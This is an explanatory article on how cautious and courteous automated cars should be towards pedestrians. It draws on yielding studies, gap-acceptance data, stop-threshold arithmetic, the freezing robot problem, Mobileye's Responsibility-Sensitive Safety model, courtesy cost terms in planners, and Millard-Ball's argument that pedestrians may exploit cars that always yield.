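# How cautious and how courteous automated cars should be towards pedestrians

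## What yielding involves, and how caution differs from courtesy

In an automated car, software does all the driving during a trip, with no human ready to take over. Some already carry paying passengers as robotaxis in mixed traffic, meaning on streets shared with human-driven vehicles. Pedestrians often cross these streets where there is no traffic light, and when a car meets one, it must stop, slow down or go first. Human drivers choose by habit, by glancing at the other person and sometimes by recalling the law, but engineers must program an automated car's choice in advance. This has started an argument about whether automated cars should give way to pedestrians more readily than human drivers do, what burdens this would place on passengers and other road users, and who should bear them.

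### One crossing

A woman stands at the kerb of a zebra crossing on a two-lane street with no signal. A car in the near lane is 64 metres away, approaching at 50 km/h, and at that speed will reach her in about 4.6 seconds. The street is 5.85 metres wide, and at a walking pace of 1.31 metres a second she needs about 2.2 seconds to clear the near lane. These figures come from a virtual-reality experiment in which 20 people wearing headsets looked for traffic and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) analysed the experiment in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*.

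Priority is the entitlement, in law or by custom, to go first. A pedestrian usually has it on a zebra crossing, though drivers' exact duty varies from place to place. Yielding is slowing or stopping so that someone else can go first, whether or not they have priority. The legal phrase "give way" has a slightly different meaning. Under the road traffic convention published by the Dutch government (Overheid.nl, 2016), a driver giving way to other vehicles must not carry on if that might force their drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver who arrives late enough could satisfy that rule without stopping.

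The woman also has to decide whether to step out in the time available before the car arrives, a decision researchers call gap acceptance. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar, 2021) defines the critical gap as the gap that a pedestrian is equally likely to accept or refuse. *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014) cites a 1955 field study in which about half of pedestrians accepted gaps of four to five seconds and almost nobody accepted 2.5 seconds or less. Based on that study, she is about as likely to step out as to wait.

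The car's speed may affect whether a pedestrian crosses, but the evidence conflicts. A faster car is farther away when it is the same number of seconds from the pedestrian, and Wang and colleagues' participants tended to accept more gaps when the car was faster, although with so few people the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar found no effect of speed at a crossing in Tehran. A meta-analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues, summarised by the Athens road-safety group NRSO, found the opposite, with each added unit of vehicle speed cutting the odds of crossing by a tenth. If Wang and colleagues' virtual-reality result is right, people step out in front of faster cars with less time to spare.

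Suppose she steps off at once and the car holds its speed. She leaves the near lane about 2.3 seconds before the car reaches the spot. The time between one road user leaving a place and the other arriving there is called the post-encroachment time. Now suppose she hesitates for three seconds before stepping off. By then the car is 22 metres away, and she will still be in front of it when it arrives. The time to collision, which is how long until they would hit each other if both kept their present motion, is about 1.6 seconds. A lower time to collision generally means a more critical encounter (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026, *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*).

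Safety researchers rely on these two measures because crashes are too rare to reveal much about any one street. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) had ten people walk back and forth across the fixed route of a wheeled robot on a campus in Linz. Each measure suits a different outcome, so they used post-encroachment time for people who crossed ahead of the robot and time to collision for people who stopped to let it pass. Those who crossed without a warning left just under three seconds on average. The woman's 2.3 seconds is shorter, and a small robot is much less frightening than a car at 50 km/h.

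### Four cars at the same kerb

Caution here means driving in a way that keeps the chance and severity of a collision low, even though it takes more time. Courtesy means accepting a disadvantage to spare another road user inconvenience. Stopping for a pedestrian is usually both cautious and courteous, which is why people treat the two as the same thing.

If the car starts braking gently 60 metres away and stops well short of the crossing, the woman can walk across at her own pace. The car has been cautious, because a collision was never likely, and courteous, because its passengers waited a few seconds so that she didn't have to.

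A different car starts braking at the same place and drops to a speed from which it could stop if she stepped out. She stays where she is, and it rolls through ahead of her. It has been cautious without being courteous. Nobody was in danger, but she waited. (If she had priority, the car may also have broken the law, which is a separate complaint.)

A third car stops and flashes its lights to invite her over while traffic in the next lane keeps moving. This is courteous, because its passengers lose time for her sake, but incautious, because it sends her towards a driver who may not be able to see her past the stopped car. A car that holds 50 km/h and makes her jump back is neither cautious nor courteous.

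Courtesy is harder to pin down than these cases suggest, because inconvenience has to be measured against something. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, define the inconvenience a car causes as

max {0, cost to the person given what the car does − cost to the person in a comparison case}

and then offer three comparison cases. The car might not have been there at all, it might have devoted itself entirely to helping the person, or it might have carried on as it was. In one of their simulations a human driver wants to turn right across the path of an automated car. If the comparison is an empty road or a perfectly helpful car, the courteous car slows and lets the human go first. If the comparison is a car that carries on as before, the courteous car goes first, since the human would have had to wait anyway. The same goes for the woman at the kerb. Whether the car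 that rolled through ahead of her cost her anything depends on whether she was entitled to expect a clear road, and that brings priority back into a definition that seemed to do without it.

A later paper, *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020), instead measures how much the car's presence changes what the other person does. If a pedestrian walks behind a car instead of in front of it and loses no time, the car has caused no inconvenience under Sun and colleagues' definition but has interrupted the pedestrian's plan under the later one. Both definitions concern other drivers, so applying them to pedestrians is an extension, though a natural one.

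### How often human drivers yield

The fullest figures come from Minnesota. For *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections*, Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023) filmed daytime traffic at 18 intersections without signals in the summer of 2021. One trained observer coded 3,314 meetings between a driver and a pedestrian, and drivers yielded in 40 percent of them. The rate ranged from zero at two sites to 70 percent at the busiest. Two sites with rates near 70 percent accounted for almost half the meetings, and drivers at the other 16 yielded only about 17 percent of the time.

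Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety*, used the same data to test how well language models predict a driver's choice. They also broke down the yielding rates by what oncoming drivers did. When an oncoming driver yielded, 75 percent of drivers did too, compared with 3 percent when the oncoming driver did not yield and about 45 percent when there was no oncoming car.

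In the regression in both papers, which holds other factors fixed, a driver's odds of yielding are 81 percent lower when an oncoming driver yields, whereas the raw rates show the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers may think the other car has already taken care of the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to confounding, meaning that the raw rates also reflect other differences between the situations. But the regression is flawed too, because one of the factors it holds fixed is the car's speed near the intersection, and a yielding car is slow there because it is yielding (10 mph on average, against 27 mph for the rest). Adjusting for speed therefore removes part of the behaviour being studied. The raw rates of 75 and 3 percent describe these streets well enough, but they are weak evidence that one driver's yielding causes another to yield.

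Yielding also varied with the kind of pedestrian. Drivers yielded to 54 percent of people with a pushchair or small child, 46 percent of people simply on foot, 32 percent of people with a dog and 17 percent of people walking a bicycle. The percentages for the rarer categories are probably based on few cases. Drivers yielded 69 percent of the time at crossings with two plain white lines and 10 percent of the time where there was no marking, but only three sites had those lines and two of them were the busy ones, so the effect of the lines is hard to separate from that of the location.

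Whether a driver yields may depend more on what the pedestrian does than on who the pedestrian is. In *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior*, Shaon, Schneider and colleagues (2018) sorted 179 observations from two Wisconsin crosswalks by how assertive the pedestrian was. Drivers yielded to 71 percent of people who walked out without stopping, 30 percent of those who stopped but stood close and watched the traffic, and 3 percent of those who hung back or looked elsewhere. The 71 percent figure partly follows from the definition, since a driver has little choice when someone walks straight out. The 3 percent figure is more informative, though some of those people may not have wanted to cross, and a driver cannot easily tell.

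Elsewhere the rates are mostly lower. *Exploratory Analysis of Driver Yielding at Low-Speed, Uncontrolled Crosswalks in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* reports that drivers yielded on 60 of 364 occasions, or 16 percent, across 20 intersections. The Tehran rate was 20 percent. Road design can raise yielding rates greatly. In the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Motorist Yielding to Pedestrians at Unsignalized Intersections*, every site with a red signal or beacon for pedestrians had a rate above 94 percent.

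### More cautious than which human?

Because drivers' yielding rates vary so widely, "more cautious than a human driver" means little unless it specifies which driver. The average driver is a poor standard. A car that yielded half the time would yield more often than the Minnesota average but still fail to yield to half the pedestrians. A car that matched the local average at each intersection would never yield at two of them.

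At crossings, the lawful driver is a much higher standard than the average driver. Most American states require drivers to yield to a pedestrian within a crosswalk if there is time, and Shaon and colleagues note that drivers often break these laws. China's law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, but few do so voluntarily, according to *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*. Away from crossings, the law may require drivers to do much less for pedestrians, and a kind average driver could well be more courteous than one who only follows the law.

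The best driver is alert, unhurried and skilled, and slows before a parked van because a child might be behind it. This driver is an ideal that none of the roadside counts measures. An observer might not even record such a driver as yielding especially often, since someone who slows early enough can let a pedestrian pass without visibly giving way. Counts of yields measure courtesy much better than caution, so comparing an automated car with the best driver requires approach speeds, times to collision and post-encroachment times.

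### The dispute

Those who want automated cars to yield more than human drivers do argue that the party creating the risk should accept the delay, since the car supplies nearly all the force in a collision and the pedestrian takes nearly all the injury. They can add that present habits are unfair to pedestrians, who often don't dare to use their right to cross. In a Wisconsin survey cited by Shaon and colleagues, 39 percent of respondents thought local pedestrians would not cross at a marked crosswalk on a quiet two-lane road with a car approaching, even if the driver had time to stop. For a major four-lane road, the figure was 70 percent. Earlier studies reviewed by Shaon and colleagues found that drivers yielded more often to white pedestrians, and a car trained to match average behaviour could do the same. Sun and colleagues point out that designers could set courtesy above the human level,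 particularly when a car has no passengers to delay.

The argument against yielding too readily is that the car obstructs traffic and confuses the pedestrians it stops for. Drivers rely on informal expectations as well as rules. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) gives the example of a woman who was extremely cautious at stop and yield signs and had four accidents in four years. None was legally her fault, and in three of them another vehicle hit her from behind. A single unusual driver proves little, and one could equally blame the people following her too closely. Still, it is plausible that unexpected caution causes accidents, and removing the driver may make the problem worse. The paper calls the result a "social interaction void": when a car stops for someone at the kerb who is only waiting for a bus, there is no driver for that person to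 wave on. Car and pedestrian each wait for the other while a queue builds. In the extreme case, a robot rates every move as too risky and stops making progress, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

Much of this disagreement is about courtesy. Hardly anyone who worries about obstructive cars wants them to pass closer to people or approach them faster. Many of these critics would be satisfied with a car that slowed early and then took its turn, but someone who thinks the pedestrian should have gone first would not. Where the two camps differ over caution, they disagree about the factual question of whether a car that nearly always stops makes the street safer once the drivers behind it and the pedestrians in front of it have adjusted.

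## How caution and courtesy enter the car's planning software

An automated car's software deals with a pedestrian in four steps. It detects the person, predicts where they will go, scores the car's possible motions, and turns the best-scoring motion into braking or acceleration. Engineers build in caution and courtesy mostly at the scoring step, by choosing how heavily to penalize a collision compared with a delay and how much a pedestrian's wait counts compared with a passenger's.

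### From detection to braking

Finding pedestrians in camera images is the most mature part of the process. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of research on how automated cars deal with people, reports that neural networks have largely replaced older techniques for this, and that engineers increasingly add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Keeping track of each person is harder, because people walk behind one another and behind parked vans. The review also describes a cruder safeguard beneath the rest of the software, which needs no prediction and stops the car if the lidar detects anything within a short distance.

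Prediction matters because the woman at the zebra crossing is standing still. If the software assumed that everyone keeps their present speed, it would have her standing there for ever. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, instead tie her likely movement to the car's:

predicted walking speed = normal walking speed ÷ (1 + e^(c − m))

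Here m is the number of seconds between her reaching the car's path and the car arriving there, and c is larger for more cautious pedestrians. The formula's output, a share of normal walking speed, can also serve as the chance that she crosses. The car 64 metres away at 50 km/h will arrive in 4.6 seconds, and she needs about 1.1 seconds to walk to the middle of its lane, so m is 3.5 seconds. A bold pedestrian with c = 2 then has an 82 percent chance of crossing, and a wary one with c = 5 has an 18 percent chance. If the car slows to 30 km/h, m rises to 6.6 seconds and the wary pedestrian's chance rises to 83 percent. Predicting whether she will cross therefore depends on the car's next action, which the planner has not yet chosen.

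*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports the same dependence in simulated encounters. Pedestrians gave way most often when they were close to the car and already slow or slowing, and also when a nearby car was speeding up. A computer model generated these encounters, so they are weak evidence about real pedestrians.

Predictions also get vaguer the further ahead they reach. *How far ahead should autonomous vehicles start resolving predicted conflicts*, which deals with other vehicles, describes how this makes more of the road look occupied. A car that reacts to distant conflicts is safer, but it may slow down for many that would have resolved on their own.

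Once the software has a prediction, it adds up the penalties for each candidate motion and picks the motion with the lowest total. It carries out only the beginning of that motion, then plans again with fresh information. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the car plans one second ahead in ten steps, performs the first step and replans. Because the car replans constantly, it rarely has to commit early, which matters a good deal for caution.

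### When a stop is worth making

The simplest rule for caution leaves out the replanning and gives the car one choice, to stop or to go. Let p be the chance that the pedestrian steps out. If the car stops and she stays where she is, the stop was needless and costs D. If the car goes and she steps out, there is a collision, which costs H. On average, going costs pH and stopping costs (1 − p)D, so the car should stop when

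pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + H).

Suppose a needless stop wastes 8 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The threshold for stopping is then 8 ÷ 1,000,008, or about a 1 in 125,000 chance that the person will step out, and nearly everyone at a kerb is above it. A man waiting for a bus might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping into the road without looking. The expected loss from driving past him is 100 seconds, compared with 8 for stopping.

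A million seconds is low for a death, so the problem is not that H is too large. Forty years of life is about 1.26 billion seconds, which would put the threshold at around 6 in a billion. Many collisions are not fatal, so the right average for H is below 1.26 billion seconds. Raising D doesn't help much. If the stop also delays ten people in the cars behind by 8 seconds each, D becomes 88 seconds and the threshold 0.000088, and the car still stops for the man at the bus stop.

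Nobody can estimate p precisely enough to apply the rule properly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove that if something happens once in N trials on average, there is a fair chance of seeing N trials without it. They use this to argue that test mileage cannot show a car to be safe, but it applies equally to pedestrians. If people like the man at the bus stop stepped out at exactly the threshold rate of one in 125,000, engineers who watched 125,000 of them would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none step out. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold, they would have to watch about 375,000 and see none step out. They would also have to agree on which people are similar enough to him to count.

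Real planners weigh crashes against time in a similar way. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing the safety-efficiency balancing of automated vehicle car-following*, set the risk, severity and monetary cost of crashes against the value of travellers' time to decide how an automated car should follow the vehicle in front. A following car can adjust its distance gradually, though, so the balance can be an intermediate distance.

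The threshold rule does not account for the pedestrian's own time. A car that follows it is very cautious and constantly stops for her, but any courtesy is accidental. If a railing, for instance, made it impossible for her to step out, the car would never stop for her, however long she had been waiting for a gap.

### The freezing robot problem

The threshold becomes unworkable when several people are nearby. If twenty people are standing near the road and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is about 0.2 percent, or 250 times the threshold. Every way forward then looks too dangerous. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). A robot in this state may stand still or make pointless manoeuvres.

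Trautman and Krause argued that robots freeze mainly because their software has no model of cooperation, rather than because its predictions are uncertain. Uncertainty can contribute, since if the software allows for each person being anywhere within a wide area, these areas soon overlap and cover the whole route. But as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes their argument, even a robot that predicts each person's path perfectly can freeze without a model of cooperation. If four people walk side by side down a corridor towards a robot and their paths are fixed, there is no way through. In reality, two of them would move apart as the robot approached, but a planner that treats people as moving obstacles can't count on a gap that doesn't exist yet.

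An experiment in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* supports this. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without this model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

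How far this carries over to cars is uncertain. People readily make room for a small robot in a corridor, where a misjudgement means a bumped shin. If a car's software relied on pedestrians to step aside in the same way, a misjudgement could kill someone. The cooperation that a car can safely count on is mostly of a milder kind, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for two seconds while it passes. (The 2022 review uses the same name for a different problem, in which pedestrians learn that a car always stops and walk out in front of it. That car's planner could be perfectly sensible.)

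### Slowing instead of stopping

A car approaching someone at the kerb can also slow down, which the threshold rule ignores. The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds can stop within 10 metres if it is travelling at 7.8 metres a second (about 28 km/h) or less. From 50 km/h, it needs 28 metres.

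Slowing to 28 km/h delays the car much less than stopping. If the car brakes gently from 50 km/h at 2 m/s², holds 28 km/h for the last 10 metres and speeds up again at the same rate, it loses about 2 seconds instead of 8. It can also start braking later, about 43 metres from the crossing, which gives the software more time to observe the woman. At 64 metres, the software would have to predict what she might do over the next 4.6 seconds. By the time the car is 10 metres away, she may have stepped out, turned to talk to a friend or waved it on, and the software has to predict only the next 1.3 seconds.

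Slowing also makes a late mistake less serious. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is 5 metres away, a car doing 28 km/h will hit her at about 23 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h will hit her at about 49 km/h, with nearly five times the energy.

But slowing doesn't remove the freezing problem entirely. The speed from which the car can stop falls to 19 km/h at 5 metres and 11 km/h at 2 metres, so a car that always had to be able to stop short of her would creep to a halt. It can keep moving only if, by the time she could get into its path, it would already have gone by. If she needs t seconds to reach the car's path, the highest speed that leaves no gap between "can still stop" and "will already have passed" is

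speed in metres per second = 8 × (t − 0.3)

for the same delay and braking. At 28 km/h this requires t to be about 1.3 seconds, which means that at a walking pace she would have to be standing about 1.7 metres from the car's path. If she is only 1 metre away, the car has to pass at 13 km/h or less. Harder braking helps, and at 8 m/s² the permitted speed doubles. All of these speeds assume that she walks. If she might run, the car has to go slower still, so someone has to decide what the software may take for granted about her.

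### Assuming that others behave reasonably

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose a safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They start from the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers make reasonable assumptions about other people, because a driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else could do would be unable to drive. In RSS, the researchers express such assumptions as formulas. The model must match how people understand the law, allow a car to make progress, and be simple enough for engineers to verify.

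The basic formula gives the gap a car should keep from the one in front. It assumes that the leading car brakes as hard as could reasonably be expected, while the following car speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes at some minimum rate. The safe gap is the distance the following car would need to stop, minus the distance the leading car would need. If the formula assumed the leading car could stop instantly, the following car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as parked, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set the formula's values, since each one determines what a driver may assume about everyone else.

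For pedestrians, RSS uses the same method with different figures. One example is a person standing in a residential street, where pedestrians are assumed to have priority. She might set off in any direction, but the model assumes that she accelerates at 2 m/s² for no more than half a second before noticing the danger, then slows at the same rate. She covers up to 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so the car has to be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around her starting point. This is far less demanding than the stopping rule in the previous section, because it assumes that she will stop too. It is doubtful that a small child or someone looking at a phone would notice the danger within half a second.

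For a person running at 10 km/h, they put the distance that the car must leave at about 15 metres. (Putting that speed and the same figures into the basic formula gives nearer 5 metres, so the published number may rest on some further assumption.)

In this model, the car's duties depend heavily on who has priority. Where cars have priority, as at a crossing where the pedestrian faces a red signal, the software may assume that she will stay on the pavement, and the car can pass at normal speed. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, under the principle that "right of way is given, not taken". If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

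If the woman at the kerb is at a zebra crossing where she has priority, a car doing 50 km/h must start slowing at least 28 metres away unless it is clear that she is not crossing. If there is no crossing and she has no priority, the car may hold its speed. If she then steps out when it is 22 metres away, it cannot stop in time by braking at 4 m/s², and the collision is not its fault as the model defines fault. But RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Braking at 5.5 m/s² would be enough here, so a car that can brake that hard would have to do so.

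RSS treats hidden pedestrians similarly. If the software assumed that something was approaching at the worst possible speed behind every wall and parked van, the car could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore limits how fast the car should reasonably assume a hidden road user is moving. In one of the paper's examples, a child is behind a parked car, and the paper concludes that an automated car may assume the child won't suddenly come out in front of it.

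The car's permitted speed depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the child would come into view 1 metre from the car's path. If the software has to allow only for a child drifting out at half a metre a second, the car can pass at 49 km/h. If it has to allow for a child running at 10 km/h, the car must stay under 2 km/h. Neither car speed is acceptable on a street where children play, and no formula can determine which to use. The ideal driver who slows beside a parked van assumes a child's speed somewhere between these two. RSS could accommodate that driver if regulators set the maximum assumed speed accordingly, but the paper's example sets it low.

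Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if all road users follow the rules of their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The proof doesn't rule out collisions on real streets, because some pedestrians don't know the rules and won't follow them. RSS guarantees only that a car with working sensors and brakes will not be to blame, as the model defines blame. This limits how cautious the car has to be and leaves part of the risk with people who behave unexpectedly, which children are more likely than most to do.

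*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to cars with human drivers, so that the car brakes early to keep a safe distance, and repeats the warning that overly defensive driving would block traffic. A team including researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology found no comprehensive solution for crosswalks without signals, so it modified RSS for them in *Automatic Driving Passage Strategies for Signal-Free Pedestrian Crosswalks*.

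One of Mobileye's arguments against excessive caution is about courtesy. The 2017 paper describes a valid but useless rule that defines careful driving as never affecting anyone else. A car following this rule would change lanes only if the drivers around it could all carry on exactly as before. But making another driver slow down slightly is not necessarily dangerous. It does delay that driver a little, and RSS has no term for that delay.

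### Putting a price on someone else's wait

Sun and colleagues supply such a term by building their measure of inconvenience into the car's costs. Their car minimises

total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, the other person's cost − that person's cost in a reference world)

The car's own cost covers its safety, speed, comfort and progress towards its destination. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the car gives to inconveniencing someone else. At λ = 0 the car can still be very cautious, because its cost includes safety, but it gives no weight to anyone else's delay. The "max" means the car gets no credit for leaving someone better off than in the reference world. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions in which people feel losses more strongly than gains.

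The reference world is one of their three comparison cases. The car is either absent, fully helpful or keeping its course. A simple example, which counts only time and ignores the risk of a collision, can show what difference the choice makes. The woman at the kerb would wait 4 seconds if the car went first and not at all if it yielded. Yielding would delay the car by 8 seconds.

| Reference world | Her wait in that world | Penalty if the car goes first | When the car yields |
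|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 0 s | 4λ | λ above 2 |
| Car fully helpful | 0 s | 4λ | λ above 2 |
| Car keeps its course | 4 s | 0 | never |

In the first two worlds, the car yields only if a second of her time counts for more than two seconds of its own (λ above 2), because stopping delays the car by twice as much time as it saves her. The car would yield at any λ above 0.5 if three other people were waiting with her, or if she were alone and the car could let her cross by slowing early, with a delay of 2 seconds.

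When courtesy is measured against the third world, the car never yields, however large λ is. The pedestrian was going to wait 4 seconds anyway, so the car adds nothing to her wait by going first and gets no credit for sparing her the wait. A designer could therefore set λ very high and advertise the car as courteous, even though it never gives way. The right-turning driver in the paper's simulation had to wait for the same reason.

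The third comparison has some merit, since passengers have interests too and a car can't reasonably count as rude merely for being on the road. The reference world also depends on what the car was doing a moment before. If the car has already started to brake, keeping its course means continuing to brake, and the pedestrian would not have to wait. Pulling away would then add 4 seconds to her wait and incur the penalty. This discourages a car from starting to give way and then changing its mind, which pedestrians would presumably find alarming. The comparison also leaves a loophole, because a car that speeds up early makes her reference world worse and can then go first without penalty.

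The paper's tests involved simulated drivers, not pedestrians. As λ rose, the automated car left a bigger gap when it changed lanes in front of another driver, and if that driver was going fast enough, it merged behind instead. It also waited in the middle of an intersection before turning left. In another test, an obstacle blocked the car's lane and it had to use the oncoming lane. With a high enough λ, it backed up to hold off the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed. Its courtesy extended only to the oncoming driver, not to the driver behind.

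Some evidence suggests that human drivers act as if they had a courtesy term. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes filmed on a Californian motorway, fitted cost functions to 100 of them and tried to reproduce the other 53. The version with a courtesy term matched the drivers' behaviour more closely than the version without one. Engineers could therefore learn λ from human driving, but the researchers warn that a car perhaps should not aim to drive as people do. They call λ difficult to set, and who should set it is partly a political question.

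Courtesy to one person can also conflict with courtesy to another. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, give their car a courtesy term for the driver behind it. Their formula multiplies the car's own cost by cos φ and the courtesy term by sin φ, with the angle φ running from 0 to 45 degrees. At 0 only the car's own cost counts, and at 45 degrees both terms have equal weight, so the other driver's interests never count for more than the car's own. The courtesy term grows as the following driver's speed departs from the speed limit. The study includes no pedestrians, but stopping for one would force the driver behind to stop as well, which would increase the courtesy term and could make the car less willing to let anyone cross.

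### Planners that expect the pedestrian to respond

More recently, engineers have tried to handle prediction, caution and progress together at crossings without signals. *A framework for analyzing driver safety-efficiency trade-offs at uncontrolled crosswalks* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Science*) studies the problem in human drivers. Varga and colleagues cite it to support the point that an automated car at such a crossing has to choose between conservative and aggressive behaviour, and should be easy to understand as well as safe.

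Their own controller uses the walking-speed formula to predict how a pedestrian will respond to each motion the car might make. It then adds up three penalties. The first is for hard braking and acceleration. The second is for departing from a reference speed, and it also includes a weight for the pedestrian's speed. The third rises steeply as the car and pedestrian get closer. The car must also keep a minimum distance from the pedestrian, regardless of the penalties.

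The controller's caution depends on how strongly a pedestrian seems to want to cross, scored from 0 to 1. Until the pedestrian enters the crossing zone, the controller multiplies both the weight on safety and the minimum distance by this score, so someone who scores 0.2 gets a fifth of the usual clearance. Once the pedestrian is in the zone, the full values apply. This lets the car pass people who are just standing nearby, but if it underestimates someone's intention to cross, the safety margin shrinks directly.

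A second adjustment deals with the standoff in which car and pedestrian each wait for the other. If the pedestrian stands still near the road, the intention score is multiplied by 0.9^(K × seconds), where K is a setting that controls how long the car waits. With K = 1, a score of 0.9 falls to about 0.3 in ten seconds, and the car eventually moves off. Someone who hasn't moved for ten seconds in front of a stopped car probably isn't about to cross, although an elderly or partially sighted person might still be checking that it is safe. If the score were a true probability and had to fall to the 0.000008 threshold before the car moved, the car would wait 110 seconds.

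The researchers tested the controller on 25 people in a room with a street projected on one wall. Sensors tracked where participants walked, and participants used a joystick to show how much they wanted to cross. In the two measured scenarios, they started to cross, hesitated at the roadside, and then either crossed or let the car go. They encountered three controllers: the predictive one, a simpler rule-based one that yielded when the intention score was above about 0.5, and a cautious one that ignored intention and stopped for anyone near the road if the time to collision was short enough.

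| | Cautious | Simple rules | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time when the pedestrian finally crossed | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Average time when the pedestrian let the car go | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Participants who found it most appropriate | 5 | 14 | 5 |

The simple rules saved about 10 seconds in the first scenario and nearly 14 in the second. The predictive controller saved time only when the pedestrian let the car go. When people hesitated partway across, it sometimes kept adjusting its speed, and a few encounters took an extremely long time. The size of the savings also depends on how long the researchers programmed the cautious car to wait before moving off again. Participants reported their intentions by joystick, so for the two controllers that used this information, the task was easier than it would be on a street.

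The safety results are harder to interpret. Average time to collision was about 42 seconds with the cautious car and under 8 with the other two, but much of that difference reflects the time the cautious car spent standing still. The formula divides distance by the car's speed, with a minimum speed of 0.05 metres a second, so a stationary car with 5 metres to go scores 100 seconds. A second measure, based on how sharply the car and pedestrian would have to slow down to stay apart, also favoured the cautious car, but the differences between controllers were statistically significant only when the pedestrian let the car go first.

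Participants rated the cautious car at 7 out of 15 on average, the simple rules at 11 and the predictive controller at 10. Some of those who preferred the cautious car valued the caution that made it slow. One said it had looked out for them in every situation and that they felt safest with it. Another found it too passive, but thought this was not a bad thing in normal traffic because misunderstandings would matter less.

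## Whether pedestrians take advantage of a car that always yields

Varga and colleagues' participants met the cautious car only a few times. Someone who met such cars every day might learn that stepping off the kerb stops them, and do it whenever it saved a wait. Passengers would then do most of the waiting, even though the cars were just as cautious as before.

### Millard-Ball's argument

The best-known version of this prediction is in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018), which first appeared online in October 2016. It treats a crossing as a game of chicken. In that game, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. At a crossing, the car and the pedestrian each do better by going first, but they collide if neither gives way.

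A pedestrian usually gives way to a human driver, even at a crosswalk where she has priority, because she has far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. In a summary of the paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball argues that with an automated car, she knows the software is attentive and obeys the law, so she can cross "with impunity" as long as the car can see her and has room to brake.

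Local custom, as well as danger, affects whether pedestrians claim priority. In Manhattan, pedestrians often insist on their priority and drivers expect it, while in many other places people on foot let cars go first, according to a profile by UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball then worked. The Minnesota yielding rates also varied widely from place to place. If pedestrians act on what they expect drivers to do, a large fleet of cars that all behave alike could change the custom in many places at once.

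Some of the predicted change would hardly count as taking advantage. A pedestrian who starts to use a crosswalk where she always had priority is only claiming what human drivers had denied her. She would be taking advantage if she stepped out in the middle of a block, where the car has priority, because she knew it would brake. Millard-Ball expects both kinds of change, and a study that counts them together cannot show how much pedestrians exploit the cars.

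In one of Millard-Ball's three possible futures, pedestrians dominate city centres. They cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets, and cars drop their passengers at the edge of busy districts. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing such a trip to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. Cars could lose their appeal even if traffic kept moving. If each stop adds 8 seconds, as in the earlier example, a car that would otherwise travel at 50 km/h but has to stop every 100 metres would average about 24 km/h, a speed a fit cyclist can match.

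Cities could stop pedestrians from taking advantage of cars that always yield by removing crosswalks, putting railings along pavements and fining jaywalkers. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, liability for collisions would then fall mainly on pedestrians who broke the law, which would deter them further.

Finally, people may keep driving themselves. Someone who could answer email in an automated car but would get home much later might prefer to drive, because pedestrians are wary of human drivers.

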